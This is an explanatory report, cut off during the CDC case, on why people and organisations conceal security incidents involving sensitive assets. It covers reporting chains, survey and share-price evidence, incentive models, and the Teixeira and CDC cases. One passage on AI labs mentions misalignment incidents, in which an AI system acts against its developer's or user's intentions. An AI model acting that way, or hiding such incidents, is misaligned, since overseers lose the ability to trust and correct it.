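# Why organisations conceal lost, stolen or compromised sensitive assets, and how this applies to AI labs

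## What a concealed security incident is

Laboratories, armed forces, banks and technology companies keep things whose loss, theft or copying could do serious harm. They usually require staff to report such an event immediately, and the law often requires the organisation to tell a government agency or the people affected. Some incidents still stay hidden for weeks or years because someone who knew about them did not report them.

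In an invented case, an engineer at a defence contractor discovers at four o'clock on a Friday that she cannot find a portable drive that holds secret files. She last used it on Wednesday. It may be in a colleague's safe or in her car, or someone may have taken it. She has to decide whom to tell, and when. If she calls the security officer now, there will be an inquiry with her name in it, and the drive may turn up on Monday anyway. If she waits, perhaps nobody will ever ask about it.

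The drive is a sensitive asset, meaning a thing, record or file whose loss or copying could cause serious harm. Other examples are a pathogen, a launch code and a customer database. A security incident is the loss, theft, or unauthorised copying or use of such an asset, or a break-in that exposes one. The engineer is the holder, the person in charge of the asset when the incident happens. A reporting control is any rule or check meant to reveal incidents, such as a duty to report, an inventory, an inspection or a record of who opened which file. Concealment means knowingly keeping an incident from someone entitled to know about it, through silence, a false statement or a misleading label.

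Computer security staff often use "incident" more broadly than this report does. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards institute NIST, includes anything that unlawfully endangers the secrecy, accuracy or availability of information, as well as violations of security policy. That covers a flood of traffic that knocks a website offline, which this report counts as an incident only if a sensitive asset is also exposed.

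### What concealment is not

The words "knowingly" and "entitled" in the definition of concealment separate it from four situations that look much the same from outside, since in all of them an incident happened and no report arrived. US rules on classified information (government secrets that only cleared people may see) help distinguish these situations because they set out in some detail who must tell whom.

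An incident that nobody noticed is not concealed, but it can be hard to tell afterwards which incidents went unnoticed and which were concealed. In *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission*, Chernov (2015) examined 45 past disasters and separated unintended from deliberate distortion of warnings. His cases concern safety more than theft, and he chose them because failures to pass on information had played a dominant part, so they cannot show how common such failures are. In one case, a turbine rotor broke loose at Russia's Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower station in August 2009, and 75 workers died. The technical staff did not know that the bolts on the turbine's cap had been deteriorating, but the station's managers had known for months about abnormal vibrations in that turbine and did not warn headquarters. Chernov treats the case as concealment.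 He also records that operators of similar turbines had regarded minor vibrations as normal for decades, so it remains possible that the managers misjudged what they knew.

Reporting late is a different failing, and how late is too late depends on the rule. Under *Reports*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, a nuclear licensee must report a suspected theft of classified information within one hour and confirm it in writing within 30 days. Defence contractors must send their initial report "promptly", which is less precise. *Loss, possible compromise or unauthorized disclosure*, also in the Code, requires anyone who knows that classified information has been lost, or may have been, to report it immediately to a designated official. The engineer's duty therefore starts on Friday, while she is still unsure. If she forgets to call or cannot reach anyone, her Monday report is merely late.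 But if she understands that the security officer has a right to know and keeps quiet in the hope that the drive turns up, she is concealing the incident during that time, even if she reports it later.

Organisations can stall in the same way by waiting for an investigation to finish. An older Department of Defense rule required whoever handled the case to notify the office that originated the information without waiting for further inquiry.

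Staff may also honestly but wrongly judge that no report is due. Nelson and colleagues point out that staff often need further analysis to tell whether a worrying event is an incident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements* requires a defence contractor that hears of a possible violation to start a preliminary inquiry immediately, and to send the government an initial report if the inquiry confirms a loss, a compromise or a suspected compromise. The contractor therefore decides whether a suspicion has any basis. A US defence security checklist, republished in STIG Viewer's *Security Incident/Spillage* (2026), similarly encourages staff to settle a case at the lowest appropriate level once they have ruled out compromise and harm to national security. It still requires an inquiry or an investigation in every case.

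Agencies need such filters because they would otherwise be overwhelmed by reports of mislaid folders. But a manager who honestly concludes that the drive never left the building files the same record as one who writes this to get rid of a problem. Only evidence of what each manager knew at the time can distinguish the two cases.

Finally, the law permits and sometimes requires secrecy about incidents. When a loss involves a foreign government's information, the responsible US agency must inform that government of the circumstances and any findings that affect it. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency will not normally reveal the weaknesses in its own security that contributed to the loss. Withholding those details is not concealment in the sense used here, and neither is a contractor's decision to report a missing drive to the government but not to the press. However, a manager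 who marks a report "secret" to keep it from an inspector entitled to read it is concealing the incident with a misleading label.

### The reporting path

Between the missing drive and the outside world lies a chain of people, each of whom can pass the news on or stop it. The names of the posts vary between organisations, but the path generally has five links:

1. Detection. A person, an inventory count or an automatic alert has to turn up a sign that something is wrong. Whoever chooses what to count and which alerts to read decides a good deal here, often long before the incident. In the engineer's case she is the only one who has looked, so this link depends on her too.
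2. The holder, or whoever else discovers the problem. This person decides whether to tell anyone. A report made by the person or organisation at fault before anyone else finds out is a self-report.
3. The manager or security officer. They decide what the event was. At the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, for instance, the discoverer tells a security officer, who notifies the head of the enforcement and security office. The responsible manager or supervisor directs the preliminary inquiry, with a report due within 24 hours. The first official account may thus come from the unit that lost the thing.
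4. Executives, with their lawyers. They decide whether the matter leaves the organisation and in what words. Nelson and colleagues give leadership the oversight of the response, and suggest that responders seek legal advice where an incident may lead to a lawsuit or a prosecution. Public affairs staff deal with the media.
5. The outside authority. A regulator or security agency decides who else learns of it. For a defence contractor this is the government agency that supervises its security, which in turn notifies the agency that placed the contract. Affected people and the public come at the end of the path, if the news reaches them at all.

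A contractor's final report must give the full name and social security number of the person primarily responsible, any earlier losses by the same person, and the disciplinary action taken. An engineer who reports an incident may therefore end up with her own name in a government file. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires contractors to keep a graduated scale of punishments for violations and negligence.

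### What five links do to a report

A chain of fairly reliable people can make an unreliable path. Suppose that each link passes a report on with probability 0.9, and that what happens at one link has no bearing on the others. The chance that an incident gets all the way out is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or about 59%. At 0.8 per link it drops to about 33%. To get nine incidents in ten out through five links, each link would have to pass on about 98% of what reaches it. These probabilities are invented for the illustration, and real rates have to come from surveys and other indirect evidence.

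In practice the links are not independent, because the same incident passes through all of them, and an incident that embarrasses one person tends to embarrass several. Suppose that eight incidents in ten embarrass nobody and every link passes them on. The other two in ten could end a career, and each link passes those on only half the time. Each link still passes on nine incidents in ten on average, and about 81% of incidents now get through every link, up from 59%. But only about 3% of the damaging ones do. A regulator who judged the system by the number of reports would be reassured while missing nearly all the damaging incidents.

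People also influence each other along the chain. A manager who shouted at the last person to report a loss has weakened the holder's link as well as their own. A report can also pass every link and still be useless when it arrives, because each person softens it a little. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1964) argued that officials in large organisations inevitably distort what they send upwards, and that under many common conditions the distortions add up with each level, so that the top gets an overly optimistic picture. He offered this as a hypothesis and gave no data for it in the paper, but it is plausible. For example, "the drive is missing" could become "the drive is temporarily unaccounted for", and then "a routine stock check is under way".

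Real hierarchies can be much taller than five links. Brookings' *Big Bureaucracy* counted the layers in the top four ranks of the US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. It found 10 layers with 56 senior executives in 1979, and 18 layers with 143 by the winter of 1998, when news of suspected espionage broke. If each of 18 layers passed on 90% of the reports it received, about 15% would get through. But according to Brookings, half of Washington had heard about the vulnerabilities at Los Alamos, and the trouble lay in finding anyone to hold responsible. Reports have to get through, but someone who receives them also has to be responsible for the problem.

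The usual remedy for an unreliable reporting chain is a second route around it. Downs thought that duplicate channels and ways of bypassing middle levels look inefficient, but that senior officials need them to check how distorted the official account has become. The *Deployable Security Trainer Job Aid*, an older training aid for US defence staff, includes a simple second route. Staff who find unsecured classified material should notify the security manager or the head of the organisation, but should go one level higher if they think either is involved. If two routes are independent and each has a 59% chance of success, the chance that at least one works rises to about 83%. The second route adds very little if the hotline and the line manager both lead to the same executive.

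### Assets that go missing and assets that stay put

When someone steals a vial, a crate of ammunition or a laptop, a stock count can reveal the loss, but a thief who only copies an asset leaves the original in place. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for defence contractors' cyber reporting, "compromise" includes both the possible loss of an object and the possible copying of information to unauthorised media.

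The engineer's drive belongs to both groups, since the device can be removed and the files on it can be copied, and this makes her case awkward. If she finds the drive behind a filing cabinet on Monday, the inventory will be correct again and she will be tempted to treat the matter as closed. But finding the drive does not show whether someone read or copied the files in the meantime. Her reason for waiting on Friday, that the drive would probably turn up, did not address that risk.

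Copying can also be easier to conceal than the loss of a physical object. A person who hides such a loss has to explain the gap at every count until they replace the object or write it off. Writing it off does not always end the matter, since defence contractors must also report material that turns up after they have removed it from their accounts. When someone copies a file, the original stays in place, so there is no gap to explain. The only trace may be an entry in a system log, and a person may be able to conceal the copying simply by saying nothing.

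AI labs, the companies that develop advanced AI systems, hold valuable assets that can be copied, including model weights and logs. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Logs are records of what people, programs and AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with some independence) did on a system. Investigators use logs to reconstruct incidents, but logs also contain sensitive content, so the records a lab would use to detect a theft can be stolen too.

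AI labs can also have misalignment incidents, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. The rules for missing drives did not have to cover these. A misalignment incident is also a security incident if the system copies or exposes a sensitive asset in the process. Otherwise, a lab could truthfully say that it had no security incident, and different rules would determine whether anyone outside the lab was entitled to hear about the event.

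## How often incidents go unreported

Nobody knows what share of security incidents stays hidden, because researchers can count only the incidents that organisations reported and those that organisations hid but outsiders later found. The number that outsiders never found may be small or very large.

Concealed incidents that become public are an unrepresentative sample. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes how hackers stole 6.5 million encrypted passwords from LinkedIn, then published them in the hope that other hackers would help crack them. LinkedIn acknowledged the breach afterwards. The public learned of the theft because the hackers wanted help, whether or not LinkedIn already knew about it.

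According to *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?* (Sussman, 2026), attackers now sometimes approach a company's IT team privately and promise to keep the break-in secret if the company pays. If it refuses, they may publish the data or threaten to inform regulators. Known cases therefore probably under-represent victims who pay. They probably also under-represent victims of thefts that prompt no customer complaints, such as the copying of a single design file.

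Comparing published counts of incidents does not show how many go unreported. Amir and colleagues note that US public companies disclosed about 300 cyber-attacks between 2010 and 2015, while the telecoms company Verizon put the number of data breaches in the US private sector at more than 20,000. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1.5%, but this is not a reporting rate, because Verizon's figure includes companies with no shareholders to inform, and many breaches were probably too small to require disclosure. Researchers have instead tried asking people inside organisations, and inferring what companies hid from how their share prices moved.

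### What security staff say in surveys

The cybersecurity company Bitdefender has published three surveys that asked IT and security staff at companies in six countries whether they had been pressured to hide a breach. In *Shockingly, Over 42% of IT and Security Professionals Surveyed Were Told to* (2023), 42% of respondents said that someone had instructed them to stay silent about a breach they knew was reportable, and 30% admitted that they had kept a breach quiet. The share who reported such an instruction was 57.6% in 2025 and 55.2% in the latest survey, summarised in *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes* (2026).

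The question and the people who answered it changed between 2023 and 2025, so these figures may not show the sharp rise and subsequent plateau that Bitdefender describes. The first survey's question, quoted in TechTarget's *42% of IT leaders told to maintain breach confidentiality* (2023), began "Have you ever been told" and so covered a whole career. The question in Bitdefender's *Cybersecurity Assessment Report* (2025) was addressed to people who had already said they had experienced an incident or breach in the previous 12 months.

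| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | over 400 | 1,200 | 1,201 |
| Minimum company size | 1,000 employees | 500 employees | 500 employees |
| Period asked about | ever | last 12 months | last 12 months |
| Base for the percentage | everyone surveyed | apparently only those with an incident | only those with an incident |
| **Told to keep quiet** | **42%** | **57.6%** | **55.2%** |
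| United States | 71% | 74% | 68.6% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 58% | 57.2% |
| Germany | 35.3% | 48% | 57.2% |
| Italy | 36.7% | 53% | just under 50% |
| France | 26.8% | 35% | just under 50% |
| Spain | 34.8% | not surveyed | not surveyed |
| Singapore | not surveyed | 76% | over 50% |

Sussman writes that roughly half of the 2026 respondents had experienced an incident in the past year. The 55.2% who reported pressure to hide a breach are a share of that half, so they number about 330 people, or some 28% of everyone surveyed. Neither percentage can be compared with the 42% of 2023 to show a rise or fall in pressure, because the 2026 survey asked about the past year and the 2023 survey asked about respondents' whole careers.

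The change of countries also raised the average. Singapore replaced Spain in 2025 and had the highest figure. The simple average for 2025 is 57% with Singapore and about 54% without it. The other five countries averaged about 43% in 2023, so their average still rose by about 11 points, but the new wording could account for much of that rise.

The 2025 and 2026 surveys are easier to compare. The 2.4-point drop between them is well within what chance alone would produce in random samples of about 600 people, so it is not evidence of a real change. The country figures are much less reliable, particularly in 2023, when each country had fewer than 70 respondents. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of 11 or 12 percentage points, so the differences between Italy, Germany and Spain that year are not meaningful. The United States ranks high more consistently, with the highest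 or second-highest figure in both of the first two surveys and the highest in the third.

Bitdefender's own publications sometimes don't specify who answered the question. For example, *The Cost of Silence* gives the 2025 result as 58% "of respondents", which a reader would naturally take to mean 58% of all 1,200.

### What the surveys can and cannot show

The surveys are decent evidence that instructions to keep quiet about breaches occur in large companies and are not freak events. Hundreds of people reported one, including some in every country surveyed. The 30% who said in 2023 that they had kept a breach quiet themselves are perhaps stronger evidence, since people rarely gain by admitting this. If they were right that the breach should have been reported, they were describing concealment.

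Estimating the rate of concealed incidents from these answers is much harder, because each answer represents a respondent rather than an incident. A respondent whose company had ten breaches would answer "yes" whether they were told to hide one of them or all ten. Several respondents may also work for the same company and be referring to the same breach.

The answers also depend on the respondent's own view of the law. A security analyst may believe that a breach is reportable when the company's lawyers have correctly concluded that it is not. An instruction to keep an incident confidential can also be an ordinary order not to gossip during an investigation. The 2025 question reduced this ambiguity somewhat by asking about incidents that the respondent knew should be reported to the authorities. But Bitdefender did not ask whether the company eventually reported the incident, and someone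 else may have done so without telling the respondent.

Other errors lead surveys to undercount concealment. Staff whose superiors hid a breach from them cannot report being told to keep it quiet, and some who helped hide one will not admit it to a survey company. Employees who fear punishment may also never have told their managers about a breach, in which case nobody needed to tell them to keep quiet.

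The survey respondents may not be representative. Bitdefender commissioned the research firm Censuswide to run the surveys and divided the respondents equally between countries, which does not make a random sample. People who volunteer for a survey about security may also differ from those who ignore it. The results by rank don't form a stable pattern either. In 2025, 69% of top executives said they had been told to keep quiet, compared with 46% of mid-level managers. In 2026, the gap between managers and practitioners was about three percentage points. The groups differ between the two years, and executives may report more such instructions because they hear about more incidents.

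Bitdefender also has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its 2025 report follows the figures on silence about incidents by recommending compliance software, which the company sells. The answers could still be true, but Bitdefender chose the questions and the headlines, so an independent survey with a published response rate would deserve more weight.

### What share prices suggest

Amir, Levi and Livne avoided asking anyone. They looked for attacks on US public companies that had become known between 2010 and 2015, and sorted them by how the news came out. Their final sample had 276 attacks on 156 companies:

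- In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time.
- In 47 cases the company had known for at least two days and said nothing, and then an outside party discovered the attack. The researchers called these withheld.
- In the other 86 cases outsiders discovered the attack and the company treated it as immaterial, meaning too minor to matter to investors.

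They then measured how each company's share price moved, relative to the market, when investors learned of the attack. After a disclosed attack, the price fell by an average of about 0.3% over the first three days, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.72% over the month. When investors learned of an attack the company had withheld, the price fell by about 1.5% and 3.56% over the same periods. The researchers concluded that companies disclose the milder attacks and hide the more damaging ones.

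A company may need more than two days to find out what happened, so the researchers repeated the analysis, counting an attack as withheld only if the company had kept quiet for at least 14, 21 or 30 days. The results were similar. In the 30 cases where outsiders discovered the attack more than two weeks after the company knew of it, the average monthly fall was 4.83%. These results make it less likely that honest delay explains the whole gap.

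The researchers also used a simple model of voluntary disclosure to estimate when managers reveal an attack. If a company tells investors about an attack, its share price falls by the amount of the damage. If it says nothing, the price still falls, because investors suspect that it may be hiding an attack. That fall equals the probability they assign to a hidden attack, multiplied by the average damage of such attacks. A manager who cares about the share price discloses when disclosure would lower the price less than silence would.

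The damage at which the two are equal is the threshold for disclosure. Nobody can observe the threshold, but the researchers could observe the average fall after disclosed attacks. They assumed that the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and the threshold, which puts the threshold at twice the average:

threshold = 2 × 0.72% = 1.44%

suspicion = 1.44% ÷ 3.56% ≈ 0.40

On this estimate, managers disclose an attack once investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. The figure estimates how suspicious investors must be before staying silent is no longer worthwhile. It is not the share of attacks that companies disclose or hide.

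The 40% estimate is also uncertain. It rises to 45% when calculated from the three-day price falls, and to 69% when calculated from the companies' own estimates of their losses. Without the assumption of an even spread, the monthly figures support only a minimum of 20%.

A more basic weakness is that the sample includes only the 47 withheld attacks that later became public. Large thefts are more likely to come out because they have more victims who might notice. If small withheld attacks mostly stay hidden, those in the sample will be more severe on average than withheld attacks in general, which may explain some of the gap in share prices. The researchers adjusted for how often breaches become public in each industry and their result held, but this cannot correct for differences in severity within an industry.

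The price fall after an exposed attack probably reflects anger at the concealment as well as the damage. The researchers tried to separate the two, with mixed results. Severity measures that did not depend on share prices also suggest that withheld attacks were worse, but this evidence is weaker. On an index from 0 to 10, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32. The losses that companies reported were about three times as large for withheld attacks, but only 32 cases across both groups had such figures, and a gap of that size could have arisen by chance. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that companies hide worse attacks, but the question is not settled.

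Withholding in this sense is also not always concealment as defined here, because investors are entitled only to material news. The method needs a share price, so nobody can apply it to an army, a university laboratory or a privately held company. Among the listed companies, those that withheld attacks had fewer financial analysts following them and weaker corporate governance. If less scrutiny does lead to more concealment, organisations without outside scrutiny may hide more than these companies did, though this cannot be confirmed from the study.

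### What a count of physical assets can add

If the asset can physically go missing, an inspector can do better than either method. Suppose that the holders of an armoury's rifles have reported 30 of them missing. An inspector then makes a surprise count of part of the stock and finds 40 rifles missing, only 10 of which had been reported. Holders have therefore reported about one loss in four, so the 30 reports imply about 120 missing rifles. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. A laboratory could do something similar for infections by testing its staff for antibodies and comparing the results with its accident reports.

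The calculation works only if the count is as likely to reveal unreported losses as reported ones. Someone who has hidden a loss has a reason to hide it from the count too, for instance by borrowing a rifle from another unit on the day of the inspection. If they succeed, the estimate will be too low. Still, unlike surveys and share prices, a surprise count gives an outsider some direct evidence of unreported losses, though not of copied files.

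Bitdefender's percentages and the share-price results should not be used to estimate how often weapons go missing or laboratory infections go unreported, because the reporting rules, the people involved and the chances of discovery are too different.

### The range that the evidence permits

The counts from Amir and colleagues show how wide the uncertainty is even for cyber-attacks on public companies. Leave out the attacks that companies called immaterial, and 47 of the remaining 190 were withheld, or about 25%. That would be the true share only if outsiders eventually found every withheld attack. If they found fewer, the total has to be scaled up:

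| Share of withheld attacks that outsiders find | Implied number withheld | Implied share of attacks withheld |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47 | 25% |
| Half | 94 | 40% |
| One in ten | 470 | 77% |
| One in twenty | 940 | 87% |

Every row uses the same data and differs only in the assumed rate of discovery. Low rates are plausible. When the researchers compared their public cases with Verizon's counts, only about 5% of breaches had become public with the company named, although many of the rest probably involved companies with no duty to report to investors.

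The evidence therefore suggests that companies withhold reports of at least a substantial minority of serious cyber-attacks, and possibly most of them. It does not support a single percentage, or the claim that concealment has become more common since 2023. Nobody has measured how often concealed incidents are discovered, so the small number of known cover-ups does not show whether cover-ups are rare or most incidents stay hidden.

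## Why the person who loses an asset and their manager stay silent

The person who loses a sensitive asset often knows before anyone else. An engineer who can't find her drive is certain to get into trouble now if she reports it, but if she says nothing, she may get into worse trouble later or none at all.

### The holder's inequality

Let r be the cost to the engineer of reporting now, including the inquiry, a possible reprimand and embarrassment in front of colleagues. Let c be the cost to her if she stays silent and someone finds out later, and let q be the chance that someone does. Silence looks cheaper to her when

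r > q × c

Suppose r is 10 and c is 40, in whatever units she uses to weigh trouble. The two sides are equal when q = 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25, so silence looks better to her if she puts the chance of discovery below 25%. At 20%, for example, silence brings her 0.2 × 40 = 8 units of trouble on average, which is less than the 10 from reporting. At 40% it brings her 16, so she does better to report.

All three numbers are her own estimates. Excellent access logs won't affect her choice if she thinks nobody reads them. If the last colleague who reported a loss left the company a month later, she will expect harsh treatment even if the security office is gentle with honest mistakes.

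The inequality leaves out the harm that the loss could do to other people, because she doesn't bear it. That harm affects her decision only as far as she cares about it. If concern for others makes silence feel 5 units worse, she compares 10 with q × 40 + 5, and the threshold falls from 25% to 12.5%. Such concern probably leads to many reports that people wouldn't make out of self-interest alone.

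### How delay traps the holder

If the engineer waits until Monday, she has to explain both the missing drive and her delay in reporting it. If this raises r to 20 while c stays at 40, the threshold becomes 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5, so silence looks better than reporting whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%.

Suppose she hears on Monday that an inventory is coming, and puts the chance of discovery at 40%. Her expected penalty for staying silent is now 16, which is less than the penalty of 20 for reporting on Monday, so she stays silent. The same chance of discovery would have led her to report on Friday, when the penalty for reporting was only 10.

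She can fall into this trap without planning to hide anything. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that someone will discover the loss if the drive stays missing. If she knew on Friday that it was gone for good, she would report it, because the penalty for reporting is 10 and the expected penalty for silence is 0.3 × 40 = 12. But she also thinks there is a 60% chance that the drive will turn up over the weekend, and believes she would then have nothing to report. So she decides to search for it and report the loss on Monday if she hasn't found it. The expected penalty under this plan is 0.4 × 20 = 8, less than the 10 for reporting on Friday.

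On Monday the drive is still missing. Reporting the loss would now do her 20 units of harm and silence would still do her 12, so she says nothing, although on Friday she sincerely meant to report it.

The trap depends on r rising faster than c. If the penalty for discovered silence had also doubled over the weekend, the threshold would have stayed at 25%. In practice c is largely capped, because an employer can do little more than dismiss someone. An employee who already expects to be dismissed if caught has little more to lose by staying silent for another week, while each week makes a confession harder to explain.

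| When she decides | r | c | Silence looks cheaper if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Monday | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Monday, if c has doubled as well | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| Some weeks later | 40 | 40 | 100% |

In the last row, even someone who is certain the loss will be discovered gains nothing by reporting it. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that an organisation is most likely to get a report in the first few hours. Some organisations try to keep r low for longer by punishing people less severely if they report themselves.

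### Hope, shame and bad news

People who have just lost something secret rarely do a calculation before deciding whether to report it. The inequality is still a rough guide to whether a change makes them more or less likely to report, but several other things affect the choice.

Someone who badly wants the drive to be in her car may overestimate the chance that it is. If the true chance is 20% rather than 60%, searching first has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 20 = 16, and she would have done better to report the loss on Friday.

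Shame also keeps people silent. Someone who loses an asset may trust a promise that nobody will punish her and still dread telling people whose respect she values. Her employer can waive a penalty, but it has much less control over what her colleagues think of her.

People also dislike passing on bad news even when they are not to blame for it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages", in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). In their experiment, students had to tell another participant to phone home about some news. Those who knew the news was good were more likely to say so than those who knew it was bad.

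The students had not caused the bad news, so fear of punishment for their own mistakes can't explain their reluctance. However, they were dealing with a stranger in an artificial setting, while employees also have bosses and careers to consider. The experiment is most relevant to the colleague who finds the safe open, who has done nothing wrong but still has to give someone bad news.

Employees also have firm beliefs about what bosses punish, which they may never have tested on their own boss. James Detert and Amy Edmondson identified five of these in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011):

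- The boss will take criticism of a procedure personally.
- Nobody should speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages careers.

Detert and Edmondson found that these beliefs helped to predict who stayed silent, even after controlling for other features of the person and the workplace. They studied suggestions and problems at work in general, so applying their results to lost assets takes some inference. But two of the beliefs conflict directly with the reporting rules for classified information. An employee who thinks she needs solid data will wait until she is sure, although the rules require her to report a suspicion. If she thinks she must never go over her boss's head, she won't use the alternative reporting route that training materials offer when the boss is involved.

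### What employees say they would do

In most companies, the people who might hold a sensitive asset are ordinary office workers, and some say they might keep quiet about a cyber-attack. The data security company Cohesity surveyed 4,500 workers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to ITPro's *‘The worst thing an employee could do’*, 39% of the British office workers said they would not tell their company's security staff if they suspected an attack had hit them.

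Their reasons resemble the parts of r. About 17% did not want people to think it was their fault, and another 17% worried about getting into trouble. One in eight feared causing an unnecessary fuss, and 11% said they would try to fix the problem themselves. It is unclear whether these are shares of everyone surveyed or only of those who would stay silent. Either way, fear of blame was as common as fear of punishment, which suggests that a promise of leniency would remove only some of the reasons for silence.

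Ignorance does not seem to be the main cause. In the same survey, 43% of British workers knew exactly what ransomware (software that locks up a victim's files until they pay) was, compared with 30% in Germany and 28% in France. 79% of the British workers were also confident that they could recognise a malicious attack. Some were presumably wrong, but workers who feel able to recognise an attack and still would not report it need something other than more training in recognising attacks.

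ITPro also cites a 2024 report by the security company Arctic Wolf, in which a quarter of workers were too scared to report security problems. Their fear may be realistic. The security company Egress found that employers had disciplined just over half of the employees who fell for phishing messages, and that four in ten lost their jobs. If that means four in ten of those who fell for the messages, r is very high. If it means four in ten of those disciplined, about one in five of those who fell for the messages lost their jobs, which is still enough to make people hesitate to report.

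These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Cohesity asked people what they would do in a hypothetical case, and their answers may depend on whether they imagined a suspicious email or the loss of a customer database. All three companies sell security products or services and gain from alarming results. The surveys show that fear of reporting is common enough to take seriously, but they don't measure how often frightened employees stay silent about a real loss.

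### Why a low count can be a bad sign

If fear suppresses reports, the units that report the fewest incidents may be the most frightened. Edmondson came across this possibility by accident while comparing eight nursing units in two teaching hospitals for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She had expected the units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer medication errors.

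The error counts came from a larger research project, which gathered them from staff reports and patients' charts. Edmondson asked each unit's staff about their manager and working relationships. Contrary to her expectation, units whose staff gave their nurse manager and colleagues better ratings had higher rates of detected errors.

Good leadership was very unlikely to make nurses give the wrong drugs, so Edmondson suspected that it made them more willing to admit mistakes. A second researcher, who knew neither the error counts nor the survey answers, then observed the units and interviewed staff. Most of the units where people talked openly about errors had high counts, while staff in the units with low counts were more likely to expect blame.

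The study covered only eight units, and the correlation could have other causes. For instance, the better-led units might have treated sicker patients who needed more drugs. Nobody knew the true number of errors in any unit. Edmondson's explanation is still an interpretation, though the blind observer makes it considerably more credible.

She developed the idea in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake, without suffering for it. Teams that held this belief more strongly were more likely to discuss errors and ask for help. This supports the hospital finding, although the study concerned everyday work rather than the loss of dangerous or secret assets.

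A low count of reported losses can mislead an inspector. Suppose unit A loses 20 items in a year and reports 16, while unit B loses 40 and reports 8. An inspector who sees only the reports will praise unit B, which lost twice as many items and hid most of them. If unit B then gets a better manager and begins to report 30 losses a year, its security will seem to have collapsed.

A unit may file many reports because it is honest or because it is careless, so the inspector also needs a measure that doesn't depend on the staff's willingness to report, such as a surprise count of the items. The mix of reports may help too. A unit that handles thousands of items and reports one serious loss, but no false alarms or mislaid folders, is probably not reporting everything.

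### What a manager can do with the news

Suppose the engineer does tell her manager. He didn't lose the drive, but he also has reasons not to report it. Security officers will interview his staff and may question how well he supervised them, and he may lose a good engineer in the middle of a project. But he is more likely to be found out than she was if he stays silent, because she knows exactly when he learned of the loss. This should make many managers more willing to report a loss than the person who lost the asset.

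But a manager can also respond in ways that don't feel like silence. He can fix the problem locally by searching the office, warning the engineer and changing the passwords. He can pass the news on in milder words, or wait until he is certain what happened. Each of these is sometimes right, at least for an hour or two, and a manager who does one for a bad reason can usually find a good reason for it. The three cases below show managers doing all of these, for reasons that range from excusable to very doubtful.

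### Jack Teixeira's supervisors

Jack Teixeira was an airman in the 102nd Intelligence Wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He maintained computer networks, which gave him access to top-secret systems but little reason to read what was on them. Officials said he shared top-secret information, including intelligence on Russia's war in Ukraine, with other users on Discord, a chat service (Stars and Stripes, 2023). He was arrested in April 2023, aged 21, and later pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence.

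People in his unit had noticed him behaving oddly months earlier. Memos that prosecutors filed in court record that a colleague saw him taking notes on intelligence material in September 2022, and that his superiors told him to stop. In October, after he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing, they also told him to stop his "deep dives" into classified information. In January 2023 another colleague saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job.

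The Air Force Inspector General found in a December 2023 report that some people in his chain of command knew of as many as four such episodes. In one, he had written on a sticky note, and nobody checked what he wrote or whether he destroyed the note.

A smaller group had a fuller picture and intentionally withheld some details from security officials, although the rules required them to share everything, because they feared the officials might "overreact". The Inspector General judged that if anyone in this group had come forward, the authorities would probably have cut off Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months.

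The Air Force disciplined 15 people. WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023) reports that the penalties ranged from removal from their posts, including command posts, to punishment under Article 15 of the military code, which lets commanders punish misconduct without a court-martial.

The supervisors have a partial defence. Stars and Stripes reports that the investigation found no evidence that they knew about the leaks themselves. They may have thought he was a nosy young man rather than a thief. The unit also encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The Inspector General criticised this because it made it harder to challenge someone who read more intelligence than their job required. The guidance on reporting security incidents was inconsistent too.

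These points make the supervisors' failure easier to understand, but those who knew most did not make an honest mistake. They deliberately withheld details from officials entitled to them, which is concealment even though they did not know about the leak. They weighed the trouble of reporting against the harm of what they had seen, but a report was meant to let specialists find out whether there was more. A supervisor who withholds a suspicion because it seems minor is making a judgement that belongs to the security officer, usually with less information.

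### Forty-seven days at the CDC

In 2014, news that a dangerous virus had contaminated a sample took nearly seven weeks to get from a laboratory team at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to the agency's leaders. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) describes how H5N1, a bird flu virus that is deadly to poultry and can be very dangerous to people, got into a sample of H9N2, a much milder bird flu. This most likely happened on 17 January. On 12 March, the team sent part of the sample to a government poultry laboratory in Georgia without knowing that it contained H5N1.

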